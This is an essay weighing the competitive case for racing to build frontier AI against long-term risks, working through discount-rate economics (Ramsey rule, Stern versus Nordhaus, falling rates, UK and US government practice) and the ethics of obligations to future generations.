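# Weighing Competitive Necessity Against Risks Over Two Centuries: The Case of Frontier AI

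## The question and the arithmetic behind it

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called on developers to improve their models more slowly (The Straits Times, *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development*, 2026). President Donald Trump responded the next day that he wanted to keep the American lead over China because "whoever wins AI wins" (ABC7 San Francisco, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026). China's government also attacked Amodei's essay, and in December Gao Wen, a member of China's national advisory committee on AI, said that "Development is paramount" (Kanchwala, *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*).

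Amodei was arguing for pacing, which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities, without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. His critics pointed to what a country loses if it slows and its rival does not. That loss would arrive within months or years, and the people who would bear it can vote, lobby and sell their shares. Some of the harms that people fear from frontier AI (the most capable systems of the day) could last for centuries and fall mostly on people who do not yet exist. How should a decision-maker weigh the near-term loss against these long-term harms?

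### Two hundred years

A two-century horizon means counting a decision's effects for about 200 years, or roughly seven generations. Most decisions don't need a horizon that long. A company that buys the wrong machines writes them off within a decade, and a parliament can repeal a bad tax. The long horizon matters when people lose the ability to undo a harm. Nuclear waste is the plainest case. Plutonium-239, which reactors produce, takes about 24,000 years to lose half its radioactivity, so the choice of a storage site affects people who never used the electricity. The extinction of a species is also permanent. A ruler or company that controls the army, the police and the flow of information may keep power for generations, and some people fear that AI would make such control much easier to keep. Human extinction is the extreme case because nobody would be left to repair the mistake.

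Two hundred years is a convention, and it is too short for waste and extinction, but people can relate it to their own lives. The sociologist Elise Boulding reached a similar span by linking lifetimes. A person may one day hold an infant who will live to 90, and who will in old age hold another infant who lives as long. That second life would end about 180 years from now.

The best-known precedent comes from the Haudenosaunee, the confederacy of nations in north-eastern North America that outsiders called the Iroquois. Writers often credit their oral constitution, the Great Law of Peace, with the rule that people must weigh every decision's effect on the seventh generation. Written transcriptions of the law do not contain those words. The number seven occurs in a passage on leaders, whose skin should be seven spans thick to withstand anger and criticism, and the passage ends with a duty to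 keep in mind the coming generations, including the unborn. However, Oren Lyons, a chief of the Onondaga, one of the member nations, described care for the seventh generation as among the first mandates chiefs receive. His testimony carries weight because an oral law can hold more than its transcripts, but the popular wording has less support. The span is also uncertain, since one modern reading puts the living in the middle of the seven generations, which extends the duty only about 75 years past one's own death.

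### What a distant loss counts for today

Economists compare costs in different years by means of a discount rate, the yearly percentage by which they reduce a future benefit or harm when they set it beside one today. The reduced figure is the present value. With F for the future amount, r for the discount rate and t for the number of years:

PV = F / (1 + r)^t

At 3%, a bill of $103 next year counts as $100 now. The division repeats every year, so the reduction compounds. A future sum loses half its present value about every 10 years at 7%, every 23 years at 3% and every 35 years at 2%. Two centuries have room for almost twenty halvings at the highest of those rates and fewer than six at the lowest. Here is what a loss of $1 trillion counts for today, depending on when it falls:

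| Discount rate | Loss in 30 years | Loss in 100 years | Loss in 200 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | $131 billion | $1.2 billion | $1.3 million |
| 3% | $412 billion | $52 billion | $2.7 billion |
| 2% | $552 billion | $138 billion | $19 billion |

Lowering the discount rate from 7% to 2% multiplies the present value of a loss 30 years away by about four, and that of a loss 200 years away by about 14,000. An official who applied 7% consistently would refuse to spend $2 million now to prevent a $1 trillion loss in 2226.

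The argument for this result, which looks absurd, rests on investment. A fund of $2.7 billion that earns 3% a year grows to $1 trillion in 200 years, enough to compensate the victims in full. By this argument, it isn't worth spending more than $2.7 billion on prevention. The argument holds only if someone keeps the fund intact for two centuries, the return lasts that long, and money can make up for the harm. Money can't make up for the loss of a species, and after human extinction there would be nobody to compensate. Economists also discount for other reasons, such as the expectation that later people will be richer, and they combine the reasons in a formula called the Ramsey rule. The present-value formula doesn't determine which rate to use.

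### The necessity claim in three parts

The necessity claim is the argument that a party must take a risky step now, because a rival will take it anyway and coming second would be worse. It rests on three premises, and each could be true while the others are false:

1. The rival will build the technology anyway.
2. Coming second is much worse than coming first.
3. Delay would not lower the risk.

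Nobody can observe in advance whether a rival would still build a technology if the first party held back. Amodei relies to some degree on the premise that it would. In the essay that The Straits Times covered, he wrote that declining to build AI might simply place it in the hands of authoritarian powers. But a rival may continue regardless of what others do, or only as long as they continue. If its pace depends on theirs, the two sides are in a race in which each gains by moving faster but both may end up worse off. An agreement could then change what the rival does, provided each side can verify that the other is keeping its word.

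Some people inside the industry think an agreement of that kind is possible. In June 2026 Jack Clark and Marina Favaro of Anthropic called for a mechanism to let leading developers and governments jointly slow or temporarily pause frontier development (Quartz, 2026). Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September over the dangers of AI, told reporters that "mutual slowing" with China should be easy to arrange. That seems optimistic. At the Hong Kong forum, Gao Wen opposed curbing progress over any single worry, but he would accept limits on systems that could exceed their original design or rewrite their own goals. Kanchwala also reports that his fellow panellists saw room for safety cooperation with Washington. Such statements are easy to make, so better evidence is how rivals acted in the past when a competitor held back, and whether either side could have caught the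 other cheating.

The premise that second place is much worse has wide support in Washington. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said that losing the edge to China would threaten national security, and Amodei, in the essay that called for slowing down, warned that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger" to the world, according to The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026). In a post on AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic argued that the United States and its allies might lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months if they stopped Chinese laboratories from evading chip controls and from training their models on the outputs of American models.

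*Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, from ChinAI, a newsletter about AI in China, disputes the assumption that a short window will decide the contest. The newsletter points out that in January 2025 Amodei expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things to arrive in 2026 or 2027; the later post gives 2028. The change of date is weak evidence against the assumption on its own, because the contest could be decisive whenever it comes. Chen (2026) makes a better objection in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, arguing that the shared risks would remain even if one side won. The newspaper has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but this doesn't affect whether the argument is sound.

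The claim that losing the race would be "much worse" holds only for some harms. If the fear is that an authoritarian state will use AI to entrench itself, the order of arrival matters a great deal. If the fear is that developers will lose control of their own system, a careless winner is as dangerous as a careless runner-up. A lead of a year or two means a lot to a company's shareholders, but it matters to people in 2226 only if the leader turns it into a lasting advantage. The claim is therefore incomplete unless it specifies who would be worse off and for how long.

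Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the chance of an AI disaster depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can look inside it, and whether they are willing or required to hold it back when something looks wrong. He rejects the idea that the chance is fixed, like a roll of "grim cosmic dice". If he is right, extra time has value as long as developers spend it on training and inspecting models more carefully and on holding back those that look unsafe. If the odds were fixed, delay would postpone both the disaster and new medicines without making the disaster less likely.

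Trump said nearly the opposite in September, arguing that winning would itself help to deal with the risks. At the Hong Kong forum, Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, argued that evidence and market forces should set the pace. He cited civil aviation, where strict safety rules and steady innovation go together. On that view, good rules lower the risk and a general slowdown does not lower it further. Delay may also raise the risk, because a less careful developer could take the lead in the meantime.

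Everyone in this argument has a stake in it. Amodei's September essay also asked Washington to keep powerful chips and chip-making equipment from China, and Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University noted that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models, as Stan reported in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026). Chinese experts in Qi's *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (2026) argued that the American camps for and against a slowdown share the aim of containing China. These experts were speaking in a Chinese state newspaper, and China is the target of the chip restrictions. Having a stake does not make anyone wrong, but it is a reason to look for evidence from people outside the dispute.

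### Putting the pieces together

The premises and the discount rate fit into a single comparison. Let q be the probability that the rival builds the technology if the first party waits, and L the extra loss from coming second. Let Δp be the amount by which waiting lowers the probability of the long-run harm, and H the present value of that harm. Going ahead now is the better bet when:

q × L > Δp × H

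The necessity claim is that q is close to 1, L is large and Δp is close to zero. Suppose that the rival is certain to build, that coming second costs $10 billion, and that waiting would cut the probability of a $1 trillion loss in 200 years by ten percentage points. At a discount rate of 2%, the right-hand side is $1.9 billion, and the party should go ahead. At 1%, with everything else unchanged, it is about $13.7 billion, and the party should wait.

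The comparison is crude. It leaves out the benefits everyone forgoes during a delay, and it quantifies harms that may not be quantifiable. Its terms also depend on each other. If the rival builds anyway and takes less care, waiting may not help the people of 2226, in which case Δp falls to zero or below. Still, the comparison helps sort the evidence, because different kinds of research bear on different terms.

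Economic and ethical theory bear mainly on H. Economists can work out a discount rate from assumptions about growth and impatience, but they cannot derive the assumptions. Philosophers can test whether a view about unborn people is consistent and show what it implies, but this does not establish how large the risk is. Economists also use models of AI to study how large a chance of extinction a given rise in income could justify, and their answers depend on how they value the lives at stake. Game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on other people's choices, is the natural tool for q. A game theorist can prove that two parties with certain incentives will race and identify which changes would stop them, but whether Washington and Beijing have those incentives is a factual question that cannot be settled by proof.

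Surveys and market prices are evidence of how much weight people give the far future, which may differ from how much they should give it. In experiments, researchers can change one rule at a time and see whether a group leaves more for the next group, though the stakes are small and the "generations" may be only minutes apart. Historical cases have real stakes, and once the archives open, historians can check whether the feared rival was in fact building the technology. No other method tests that premise so directly. But there are few cases, and a disaster that restraint prevented leaves little trace.

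Forecasting records bear on Δp and on whether anyone can estimate it. Researchers can use them to measure how fast accuracy falls as forecasts reach further ahead, but only over years and decades, far short of two centuries. Some countries have set up public bodies to speak for future generations, and their experience can show whether an office without voters behind it can restrain a government that wants to act quickly. The conduct of AI companies and governments since 2023 is the evidence closest to the dispute, but it is also the hardest to interpret, because the parties are describing their own motives and any long-run harms have yet to occur.

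## Economic theory: discounting harms two centuries away

Economists usually derive the discount rate from the Ramsey rule. It goes back to a 1928 paper in which Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician, asked how much of its income a nation should save. Saving takes from people now and gives to people later. Spending money today to prevent a harm in 2226 does the same, so the same formula applies to both.

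### The Ramsey rule, step by step

Suppose a society judges its prospects by adding up people's welfare year by year, giving each year's welfare slightly less weight than the previous year's. The yearly reduction is δ (delta), the rate of pure time preference. Suppose also that an extra dollar adds less to a rich person's welfare than to a poor person's. Economists treat the welfare from an extra dollar as proportional to c^(−η), where c is what the person already consumes and η (eta) determines how fast the dollar's value falls as consumption rises. For someone who consumes twice as much, an extra dollar does half as much if η is 1 and a quarter as much if η is 2.

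Now let each person give up one dollar this year and invest it at a return of r, so that next year's people receive 1 + r dollars. Meanwhile consumption grows at a rate g, from c this year to c(1 + g) next year. The sacrifice costs c^(−η) in welfare. Next year's gain, after the reduction for pure time preference, is (1 + r) × [c(1 + g)]^(−η) / (1 + δ). The cost and the gain are equal when:

1 + r = (1 + δ) × (1 + g)^η

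For small percentages the right-hand side is very close to 1 + δ + ηg, which gives the Ramsey rule:

r = δ + ηg

An investment raises total welfare if it earns more than r and lowers it if it earns less, so this society should discount at rate r.

δ reduces the weight of later welfare solely because it comes later. ηg, which economists call the wealth effect, reduces the weight of later dollars because they go to richer people. With growth of 2% and η at 1.5, it adds three percentage points to the discount rate. If people expect to become poorer, g is negative and the wealth effect lowers the rate. The rate can fall below zero, in which case a future loss counts for more than the same loss today.

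The rule treats inequality between generations like inequality between people alive at the same time. A high η gives much more weight to whoever is poorer, and if growth continues, people alive now are poorer than their descendants. So among economists who expect growth, the more egalitarian will do less for future generations. *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026), an independent report for the UK Treasury, recommends an η of 1.25 for both kinds of inequality. At that value, an extra pound counts 2.4 times as much when it goes to someone with half the income.

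### Stern against Nordhaus

In 2006 Nicholas Stern, a British economist, published a review of climate economics for the UK government and called for deep cuts in emissions at once. William Nordhaus of Yale, who had spent decades building economic models of the climate, replied that most of the urgency came from Stern's discount rate. Both men used the Ramsey rule, with different numbers:

| | Stern | Nordhaus |
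|---|---|---|
| Pure time preference (δ) | 0.1% | 1.5% |
| How fast extra income loses value (η) | 1 | 2 |
| Growth of consumption per person (g) | 1.3% | 2% |
| Discount rate (r) | 1.4% | 5.5% |
| Consumption per person after 200 years, compared with today | 13 times | 52 times |
| Present value of a $1 trillion loss in 200 years | $62 billion | $22 million |

The same loss counts about 2,800 times as much at Stern's rate as at Nordhaus's. If coming second would cost a party $10 billion, waiting is worthwhile at Stern's rate when it cuts the probability of the trillion-dollar loss by more than 16 percentage points. At Nordhaus's rate, waiting is never worthwhile, because even preventing the loss with certainty is worth only $22 million.

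Pure time preference explains only 1.4 of the 4.1 percentage points between the two rates, although many accounts describe the dispute as one about impatience. The wealth effect explains the other 2.7. If Nordhaus had adopted Stern's δ and kept his other numbers, his rate would have been 4.1% and he would have valued the loss at $323 million, still less than 1% of Stern's figure. His low valuation therefore depends heavily on a forecast that people in 2226 will be about 50 times richer than people are now. Anyone who fears that AI could leave them poorer, or without control over their own affairs, has a reason to doubt his valuation that is separate from the ethics of impatience.

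### Taking the rate from markets or from ethics

Nordhaus chose δ and η so that the rule would match the actual return on capital. His main reason was opportunity cost. A project that earns 1.4% leaves future people with less than factories or research that earn 5.5%, and the same reasoning favours a compensation fund over costly prevention. He also objected to economists replacing savers' choices with their own moral views.

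Partha Dasgupta, a Cambridge economist, tested Stern's values by calculating how much saving they imply. In the simplest growth model, with no technical progress and a return on capital of R, the best savings rate is (R − δ) / (ηR). If capital earns 4%, Stern's values imply that society should save 97.5% of its income, which no society has come close to doing. Nordhaus's values imply about 31%. Technical progress lowers Stern's figure considerably, because it makes later people richer even if no one saves. Still, the test shows how much people alive now can be required to save when δ is near zero and η is only 1.

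The case for ethics begins with who takes part in markets. All of the buyers and sellers are alive, and most of them are saving for their own old age or for their children. Brody and Hughston (2018), in *Social Discounting and the Long Rate of Interest*, argue that anyone who values benefits to later generations must discount "as if one were a trustee for the future". A trustee cannot appeal to the beneficiaries' own impatience, because they have had no chance to express any. (Whether a trustee may use a positive δ at all is a question for moral philosophy.)

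Markets also offer several discount rates, but none for a period of two centuries. The longest maturity that Freeman and Groom report for inflation-proof UK government bonds is 40 years. Those bonds yield about 2%, while the US government has long used 7% as the average pre-tax return on private capital. Part of the difference compensates investors for risk, so an analyst who applies 7% to a safe benefit discounts it for a risk it doesn't carry.

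The two approaches now give almost the same discount rate for Britain over a few decades. Freeman and Groom put δ at 0.5%, η at 1.25 and growth at 1.5%, then subtract half a point because the possibility of a rare economic disaster justifies saving more. The result is 1.875%, compared with bond yields of slightly over 2%. They attribute the wide gap of earlier years partly to quantitative easing, the central bank's mass purchases of bonds, which strongly affected yields. They settle on 2% for a risk-free benefit.

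The agreement is weaker than it looks, because they also give a plausible range for each number. If every number is at the low end of its range, the rate is 0%, and if every number is at the high end, it is about 3.1%. An analyst can tolerate that spread over 30 years, but over 200 years it would put the present value of a $1 trillion loss anywhere from $2.1 billion to $1 trillion. Freeman and Groom advise against using a set rate over such a long period.

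### Weitzman's falling rate

In 1998 Martin Weitzman, an economist at Harvard, started from the disagreement over the discount rate. Suppose that nobody knows the right rate for the far future, but that it will turn out to be either 1% or 7%, with equal probability, and will then stay there. Weitzman argued that one should average the present values produced by the two rates, not the rates themselves. A $1 trillion loss in 200 years has a present value of $137 billion at 1% and $1.3 million at 7%, so the average is about $68 billion. A single rate of 1.35% gives the same result, while the average rate of 4% gives only $392 million.

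Repeating the calculation for other horizons gives a rate that falls steadily:

| Horizon | Effective discount rate |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 3.9% |
| 30 years | 2.8% |
| 100 years | 1.7% |
| 200 years | 1.35% |

The effective rate falls because the 7% case contributes less and less to the average present value. After a century it contributes less than 1%, and almost all of the expected present value comes from the possibility that the true rate is low. As the horizon lengthens, the effective rate approaches the lowest rate anyone thinks possible.

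Brody and Hughston show that the same mathematics applies when the discount rates are different people's opinions. In one version, the opinions follow an exponential distribution, with many people close to zero and progressively fewer at higher rates. If the average opinion is L, a dollar in t years is worth 1 / (1 + Lt) dollars today. With an average of 4%, a $1 trillion loss in 200 years counts for about $111 billion today.

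In 2004 the economist Christian Gollier objected that the same reasoning gives the opposite answer if we carry the cost of prevention forward to the date of the loss, instead of discounting the loss back to today. A dollar invested for the 200 years to 2226 grows to $7.32 at 1% and to about $753,000 at 7%. The average is about $376,000, equivalent to a constant rate of 6.6%. With this method, the effective rate rises towards the highest possible rate as the horizon lengthens, and almost no project aimed at the 23rd century is worth the money.

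Gollier and Weitzman resolved the puzzle together in 2010. They argued that both averages wrongly treat a dollar as equally valuable whichever rate turns out to be true. Savers who earn 7% for two centuries end up about 100,000 times richer than savers who earn 1%, so an extra dollar is worth far less to them, about a hundred-thousandth as much if η is 1. Weighting Gollier's average by these values lowers it from $376,000 to $14.63, which is exactly what a dollar grows to in 200 years at Weitzman's 1.35%. Other values of η give somewhat different rates, but the two methods still agree and the rate still falls towards the lowest possibility.

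Their result requires the uncertainty to persist. If the rate jumped at random between 1% and 7% every year, high and low years would largely cancel out and the effective rate would hardly fall. Freeman and Groom looked for such persistence in UK consumption data from 1830 to 2025. They found that ordinary fluctuations were too small and too brief to lower the rate much. The rate declined noticeably only when they allowed for uncertainty about whether the economy would enter a long period of slower growth. Even then, it fell by 0.75 percentage points over a century and changed little after that. The 1%-or-7% example therefore illustrates the logic well but is a poor guide to the size of the effect.

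A falling discount rate can lead people to reverse a plan merely because time has passed. Brody and Hughston prove that, in a world without uncertainty, only a constant rate rules this out. Under a falling schedule, a government today would discount 2120 relative to 2110 at a low rate, since both years are far away. In 2105 its successor would apply the higher short-term rate to the same two years, and might drop a restraint that had looked worthwhile. If the successor has learned that the true rate is high, it is right to change course. Otherwise the early plan was never credible, which is a problem for any AI agreement that asks later governments to keep making sacrifices for it.

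### What governments do

In 2003 the UK Treasury wrote a falling discount rate into the Green Book, its manual for judging public spending, and many other governments followed. The rate started at 3.5% after inflation, based on δ of 0.5%, η of 1, growth of 2% and a further 1% for catastrophic risk. According to the Treasury, it fell to 3.0% for years 31 to 75 and 2.5% after that, and since 2018 officials had not counted effects beyond 125 years.

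In December 2025 the government asked Mark Freeman of the University of York and Ben Groom of the University of Exeter to review these numbers. They reported in June 2026, and their proposals included a special lower rate for what they call social insurance: spending that pays off most when society is in serious trouble. Preparing for pandemics is their standard example. Spending to prevent an AI disaster would seem to qualify on the same grounds. Here is what the different schedules do to a $1 trillion loss 125 years away:

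| Green Book schedule | Years 1–30 | Years 31–75 | Years 76–125 | Present value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force until October 2026 | 3.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% | $27 billion |
| Recommended, standard projects | 3.0% | 2.5% | 2.25% | $45 billion |
| Recommended, social insurance | 1.5% | 1.0% | 0.75% | $281 billion |

The choice of category matters much more here than the half-point cut in the headline discount rate, from 3.5% to 3%. Reuters reported the cut in September (Parashuraman), and the chancellor, John Healey, confirmed it in the October budget. Ministers accepted 15 of the 23 recommendations in full and five in part (University of York, 2026).

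Neither the old schedule nor the recommended one includes a discount rate for 2226. Beyond 125 years, Freeman and Groom recommend that officials directly model a project's effect on people's wellbeing instead of using the schedule, because any estimate of the rate contains some error, which compounds every year. For projects that affect several generations, they also recommend publishing the undiscounted costs and benefits for each year, so that ministers can discuss fairness separately.

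American practice has changed more. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal regulation, sets out its method in Circular A-4. In the 2003 version, OMB told agencies to use discount rates of 3% and 7%. American Action Forum's *Comments for the Record* explains that the 3% rate represents people's preference for having things sooner, and the 7% rate represents the pre-tax return on private capital. For rules with important effects on later generations, agencies could add a calculation at a lower positive rate.

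OMB (2023) replaced that version in November 2023, dropping the 7% rate and setting a single rate of 2%, up from 1.7% in its draft. The law firm Bergeson & Campbell notes that the new circular also included a schedule of rates that fell from 2.0% for effects up to 2079 to 1.1% for effects between 2164 and 2172. For the first time, American regulators had default rates for effects nearly 150 years ahead.

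Agencies had little time to use the new circular. It applied to proposed rules from March 2024 and to the remaining final rules from January 2025. At the end of that month, President Trump ordered OMB to revoke it and bring back the 2003 version, and OMB did so in February, as *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* records. EDGI's *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy* mentions a legal objection to the reversal under the Regulatory Right-to-Know Act, which requires OMB to issue such guidance.

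The economics had not changed between the two decisions. Cordes (2026), one of eight peer reviewers of the 2023 draft, still defended an update a year after the reversal, with some reservations, in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*. Because of the reversal, the 3% and 7% rates now apply to American regulation. Agencies must report results at both, although a loss 200 years away counts about 2,000 times as much at 3% as at 7%. OMB also publishes new rates every year under Circular A-94, but the current ones do not apply to regulatory analysis (OMB 2026).

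### Why the method fails for extinction

All of these rates come from a single thought experiment, in which people move one dollar from one year to another and everything else stays the same. None of its assumptions hold if humans go extinct.

The Ramsey rule compares the value of one more dollar in different years. It doesn't measure the value of being alive to spend it, which extinction would also take away. Suppose an economist adds the same constant to everyone's welfare in every year, to express the view that life is well worth living even for the poor. The value of an extra dollar doesn't change, so δ, η, g and the discount rate all stay the same. But the loss from extinction grows, because extinction removes the constant too. Two economists who use the same discount rate can therefore disagree by any amount about how bad extinction would be.

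The alternative is to represent extinction as a fall in everyone's consumption to zero. With η at 1 or more, the formula then makes the loss infinite, and any sacrifice to reduce its probability looks justified. Weitzman ran into a version of this problem in 2009, showing that if extreme outcomes are likely enough, a society should be willing to give up almost everything to make them slightly less likely. Nordhaus replied that the result depends on letting welfare fall without a floor as consumption approaches zero, and that people accept small chances of catastrophe all the time. Nordhaus seems right about the mathematics, but his reply leaves open where the floor should be.

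Growth also depends on the decision. Freeman and Groom warn that the largest public projects "may even affect the growth rate of the economy itself" and recommend against using a standard discount rate for them. Frontier AI is a clear candidate for this category. Suppose there is a 95% chance that consumption grows by 2% a year for two centuries and a 5% chance that it shrinks by 0.5% a year, with Stern's values for δ and η. If consumption grows, a $1 trillion loss in 2226 has a present value of $16 billion. If it shrinks, people in 2226 have little more than a third of what we have, and the same loss has a present value of $2.2 trillion. The expected present value is $126 billion, and nearly 90% of it comes from the case where consumption shrinks. An analyst who puts only the most likely growth rate into the Ramsey rule would miss that part. If the choice to race or to wait changes the 5%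 probability, the discount rate depends partly on that choice, so the analyst cannot set the rate before considering how each option affects growth.

The discount rate also includes the chance of extinction. Stern set δ at 0.1% because later people might not exist, not because he thought they mattered less. If the yearly probability of extinction, called the hazard rate, is h, humanity survives t years with probability (1 − h)^t, which shrinks future benefits just as a discount rate does. A hazard of 0.1% implies an 82% chance of surviving two centuries. The old Green Book's 1% for catastrophic risk was less transparent because it mixed existential risk with the risks of individual death and of projects becoming obsolete, in unspecified proportions. Read purely as a hazard of extinction, it implies a 13% chance of humanity reaching 2226. Freeman and Groom keep the 1% but now justify it as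 an allowance for ordinary economic risk.

Adding the annual risk of extinction to the discount rate makes sense for benefits that only survivors can enjoy. A sea wall built for 2226 is worth less if humanity may not survive until then. But the same method gives the wrong answer when the spending would reduce the risk itself. Suppose every year of human life is equally valuable, there is no pure time preference, and the annual risk h stays constant. Humanity can then expect to survive about 1/h more years, which is 100 years at a risk of 1% and 1,000 years at 0.1%. Permanently cutting the risk from 1% to 0.1% would therefore add about 900 years, but an analyst who kept 1% in the discount rate would count almost none of that gain.

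The calculation also shows why safety in one period raises the value of safety in another. Removing a one-off risk of 1% is worth ten years of everyone's present welfare if the later hazard is 0.1% a year, but only one year if it is 1%. Adding Nordhaus's pure time preference of 1.5% to the smaller hazard reduces the value to about seven months. An analyst comparing going ahead with waiting can also mistakenly count the same danger twice, once in the probability that waiting would reduce and again in the discount rate.

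Economists who agree on this algebra could still disagree about slowing an AI project. The decision depends on moral judgements about δ and about whether it is a loss when people who might have lived never do. It also depends on how likely extinction is and how much a delay would reduce that likelihood, neither of which can be derived from a theory of saving. Growth, by contrast, can be estimated from historical data, but the British consumption series that Freeman and Groom used covers 195 years, slightly less than the two centuries over which economists would have to project it.

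## Ethical theory: what the living owe to people not yet born

Frank Ramsey set pure time preference at zero. He called it "ethically indefensible" to discount later enjoyments and blamed the habit on weak imagination. Most moral philosophers since have agreed with him, though they agree much less about what the living owe to people who may never exist.

### Whether later lives count for less

The modern attack on pure time preference grew out of a dispute over energy policy. In *An Attack on the Social Discount Rate* (1981), the Oxford philosopher Derek Parfit rejected the discount rate that economists apply to public projects with distant benefits. He returned to the subject in 1992 with the economist Tyler Cowen. They imagined a 21-year-old who learns that she will die of cancer because Cleopatra once wanted another helping of dessert. The two thousand years between the dessert and the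 death don't make the death any less bad.

Cowen and Parfit accepted other reasons for discounting, such as uncertainty and the wealth effect, but thought analysts should adjust for each directly, since none grows by a fixed percentage every year. Similarly, they thought that people who worry that a zero rate would demand endless sacrifice from the living should limit what any generation has to give up. Suppose the same sum could prevent either a small disaster in 2030 or a vast one in 2226. Preventing either would require the same sacrifice, but a high discount rate would favour preventing the small one.

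Pure time preference also discriminates between people who are already alive. Crooked Timber's *"Future generations" are already here* (2012) points out that generations overlap, so a planner who gives less weight to later years also gives less weight to the lives of the young. At a pure time preference rate of 3% a year, the whole life of someone born 25 years after you counts for less than half as much as yours.

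### Favouring one's own time and kin

The one ethical defence of pure time preference that many critics take seriously is that people may favour those close to them. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen develops it in *‘The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿’?*. A man who cares most about his wife doesn't think that other people have a lower moral status. Likewise, a generation might care more about its children than about its great-grandchildren without regarding the latter as inferior. Mogensen calls this discounting for kinship.

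Parfit had dismissed the idea in less than a page, partly because he thought that kinship makes no difference to the wrongness of inflicting grave harm. Mogensen finds this hard to believe, since most people would think it much worse to divert a runaway trolley onto their own child than onto a stranger. Parfit's stronger objection is that kinship only adds to the concern that people owe everyone. This extra concern may shrink to nothing but cannot become negative, so a distant descendant should never count for less than a stranger who is alive now.

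Mogensen accepts this limit and shows how much it rules out. At Nordhaus's 1.5% pure rate of time preference, one person today counts as much as 1,710 people 500 years from now, so anyone who defends that ratio must also prefer one of their own to 1,710 living strangers. Over 200 years the ratio is about 20 to one. Some parents would accept that ratio for their own child, but it is a strange basis for public policy.

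Kinship also gives people no reason to prefer living strangers to unborn ones. To get round this, Mogensen asks what all living people may do together. Suppose two mothers, strangers to each other, can jointly save two of three drowning people, and two of the three are their own children. Neither mother has a personal reason to prefer saving both children to saving her own child and the third person, but together they do. Living humanity might likewise favour the next generation, whose members are its children, over later ones.

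His example is climate policy, where governments negotiate on behalf of almost everyone. A company or a single government in an AI race cannot use the argument as easily, because most of the people it puts at risk are other people's descendants. Floris (2026) proposes a more general compromise, in which people in the distant future already have rights but the rights of the living are more stringent.

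### The non-identity problem

All of this treats the people of 2226 as a fixed group whom present choices can help or harm. Parfit pointed out that present choices also determine who those people will be, which leads to what he called the non-identity problem. Everyone grows from a particular egg and sperm, so if your parents had conceived a month later, they would have had a different child.

Suppose a government must choose between racing to build advanced AI and pacing its development. Racing brings cheaper goods and better medicine within a decade, but it also lets a small group take lasting control. Ten billion people in 2226 then live under constant surveillance, and their lives are cramped but still worth living, say 40 on a scale of 100. If the government chooses pacing, the benefits arrive later, nobody seizes control, and ten billion people in 2226 have lives that score 80.

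Fast AI closes some firms and creates others, so people move to different cities, meet different partners and have children at different times than they would have under pacing. After several generations, hardly anyone is alive who would have existed under the other policy. Suppose Ada lives under surveillance in 2226, and her great-great-grandparents met because of the race. If the government had chosen pacing, she would never have existed, so she can't say that racing made her worse off. Almost no one else alive in 2226 can say so either, and the people who lived through the first decades gained, so it is hard to name anyone whom the government has harmed.

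Most people still think that the government chose badly. Parfit agreed, and proposed that when the same number of people will live either way, the outcome is worse if those who live are worse off than the people who would otherwise have lived. By that principle 40 is worse than 80, even if no one can identify a victim. David Boonin instead accepts that such a choice harms no one and is therefore not wrong. Others, such as Rahul Kumar, argue that people can have a complaint as members of a type. On this view a government can wrong the citizens of 2226 whoever they turn out to be, much as a school that ignores a cracked ceiling wrongs next year's pupils before anyone has enrolled.

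The non-identity problem gets worse the further ahead we look. A child born this year will exist whatever governments decide next year, and could live past 2110. Most harms in the next few decades will therefore have victims in the ordinary sense, meaning people who would otherwise have been better off. A harm in 2226 may have no such victims, because the decisions that led to it may also have changed who was born.

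### What each view implies about extinction

On a person-affecting view, an act is bad only if it is bad for particular people who exist or will exist whatever anyone chooses. On an impersonal view, the welfare of possible future people counts whoever they turn out to be. Some philosophers hold a wider version of the person-affecting view, which allows them to match the people in one future with the people in another and compare them pair by pair. The views diverge over extinction and over a lasting AI dictatorship:

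| | Extinction this century | Dictatorship in 2226, same number of people either way |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow person-affecting view | Terrible for those it kills; the absence of later people is no further loss | Bad for nobody in 2226, since other people would have lived instead |
| Wide person-affecting view | Usually the same | Bad, because the people who live are worse off than their counterparts |
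| Impersonal view that adds up welfare | Terrible for those it kills, and all later good lives are lost too | Bad, in proportion to the lost welfare |

Parfit compared a war that kills 99% of humanity with one that kills everyone. On a person-affecting view, the second war is worse by about 80 million deaths. Parfit thought it was many times worse because it would also prevent all the lives that might have followed.

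Even if only people now alive count, they have a strong reason to avoid extinction, because it would kill them. But if AI could cure diseases that will otherwise kill them, a person-affecting theorist may accept some chance of extinction. In 2026 the philosopher Nick Bostrom calculated how large a chance. The same gamble looks far worse to someone who counts all later lives.

Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, reject the narrow view because it cannot compare any two futures with different populations. They also point out that the wide and impersonal views largely agree about AI dictatorships, so an argument about dictatorship needs fewer disputed assumptions than one about extinction. Some people have shifted their attention from extinction toward dictatorship. Hutchinson (2026), in *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*,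 suspects that faster AI progress, worries about American government and better prospects for controlling AI all contributed, though she thinks social influences may also explain some of the shift.

### Just savings

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls rejected the utilitarian approach of adding up welfare across generations. He asked instead which principles people would choose if they didn't know their own wealth, talents or generation. He argued that they would reject both a rule that let early generations consume everything and one that kept early generations poor to make later ones rich. Rawls called the resulting rule the just savings principle. He gave no exact saving rate, but expected poor societies to save less than rich ones. Once a society has secured just institutions, it may stop adding to its capital as long as each generation preserves those institutions.

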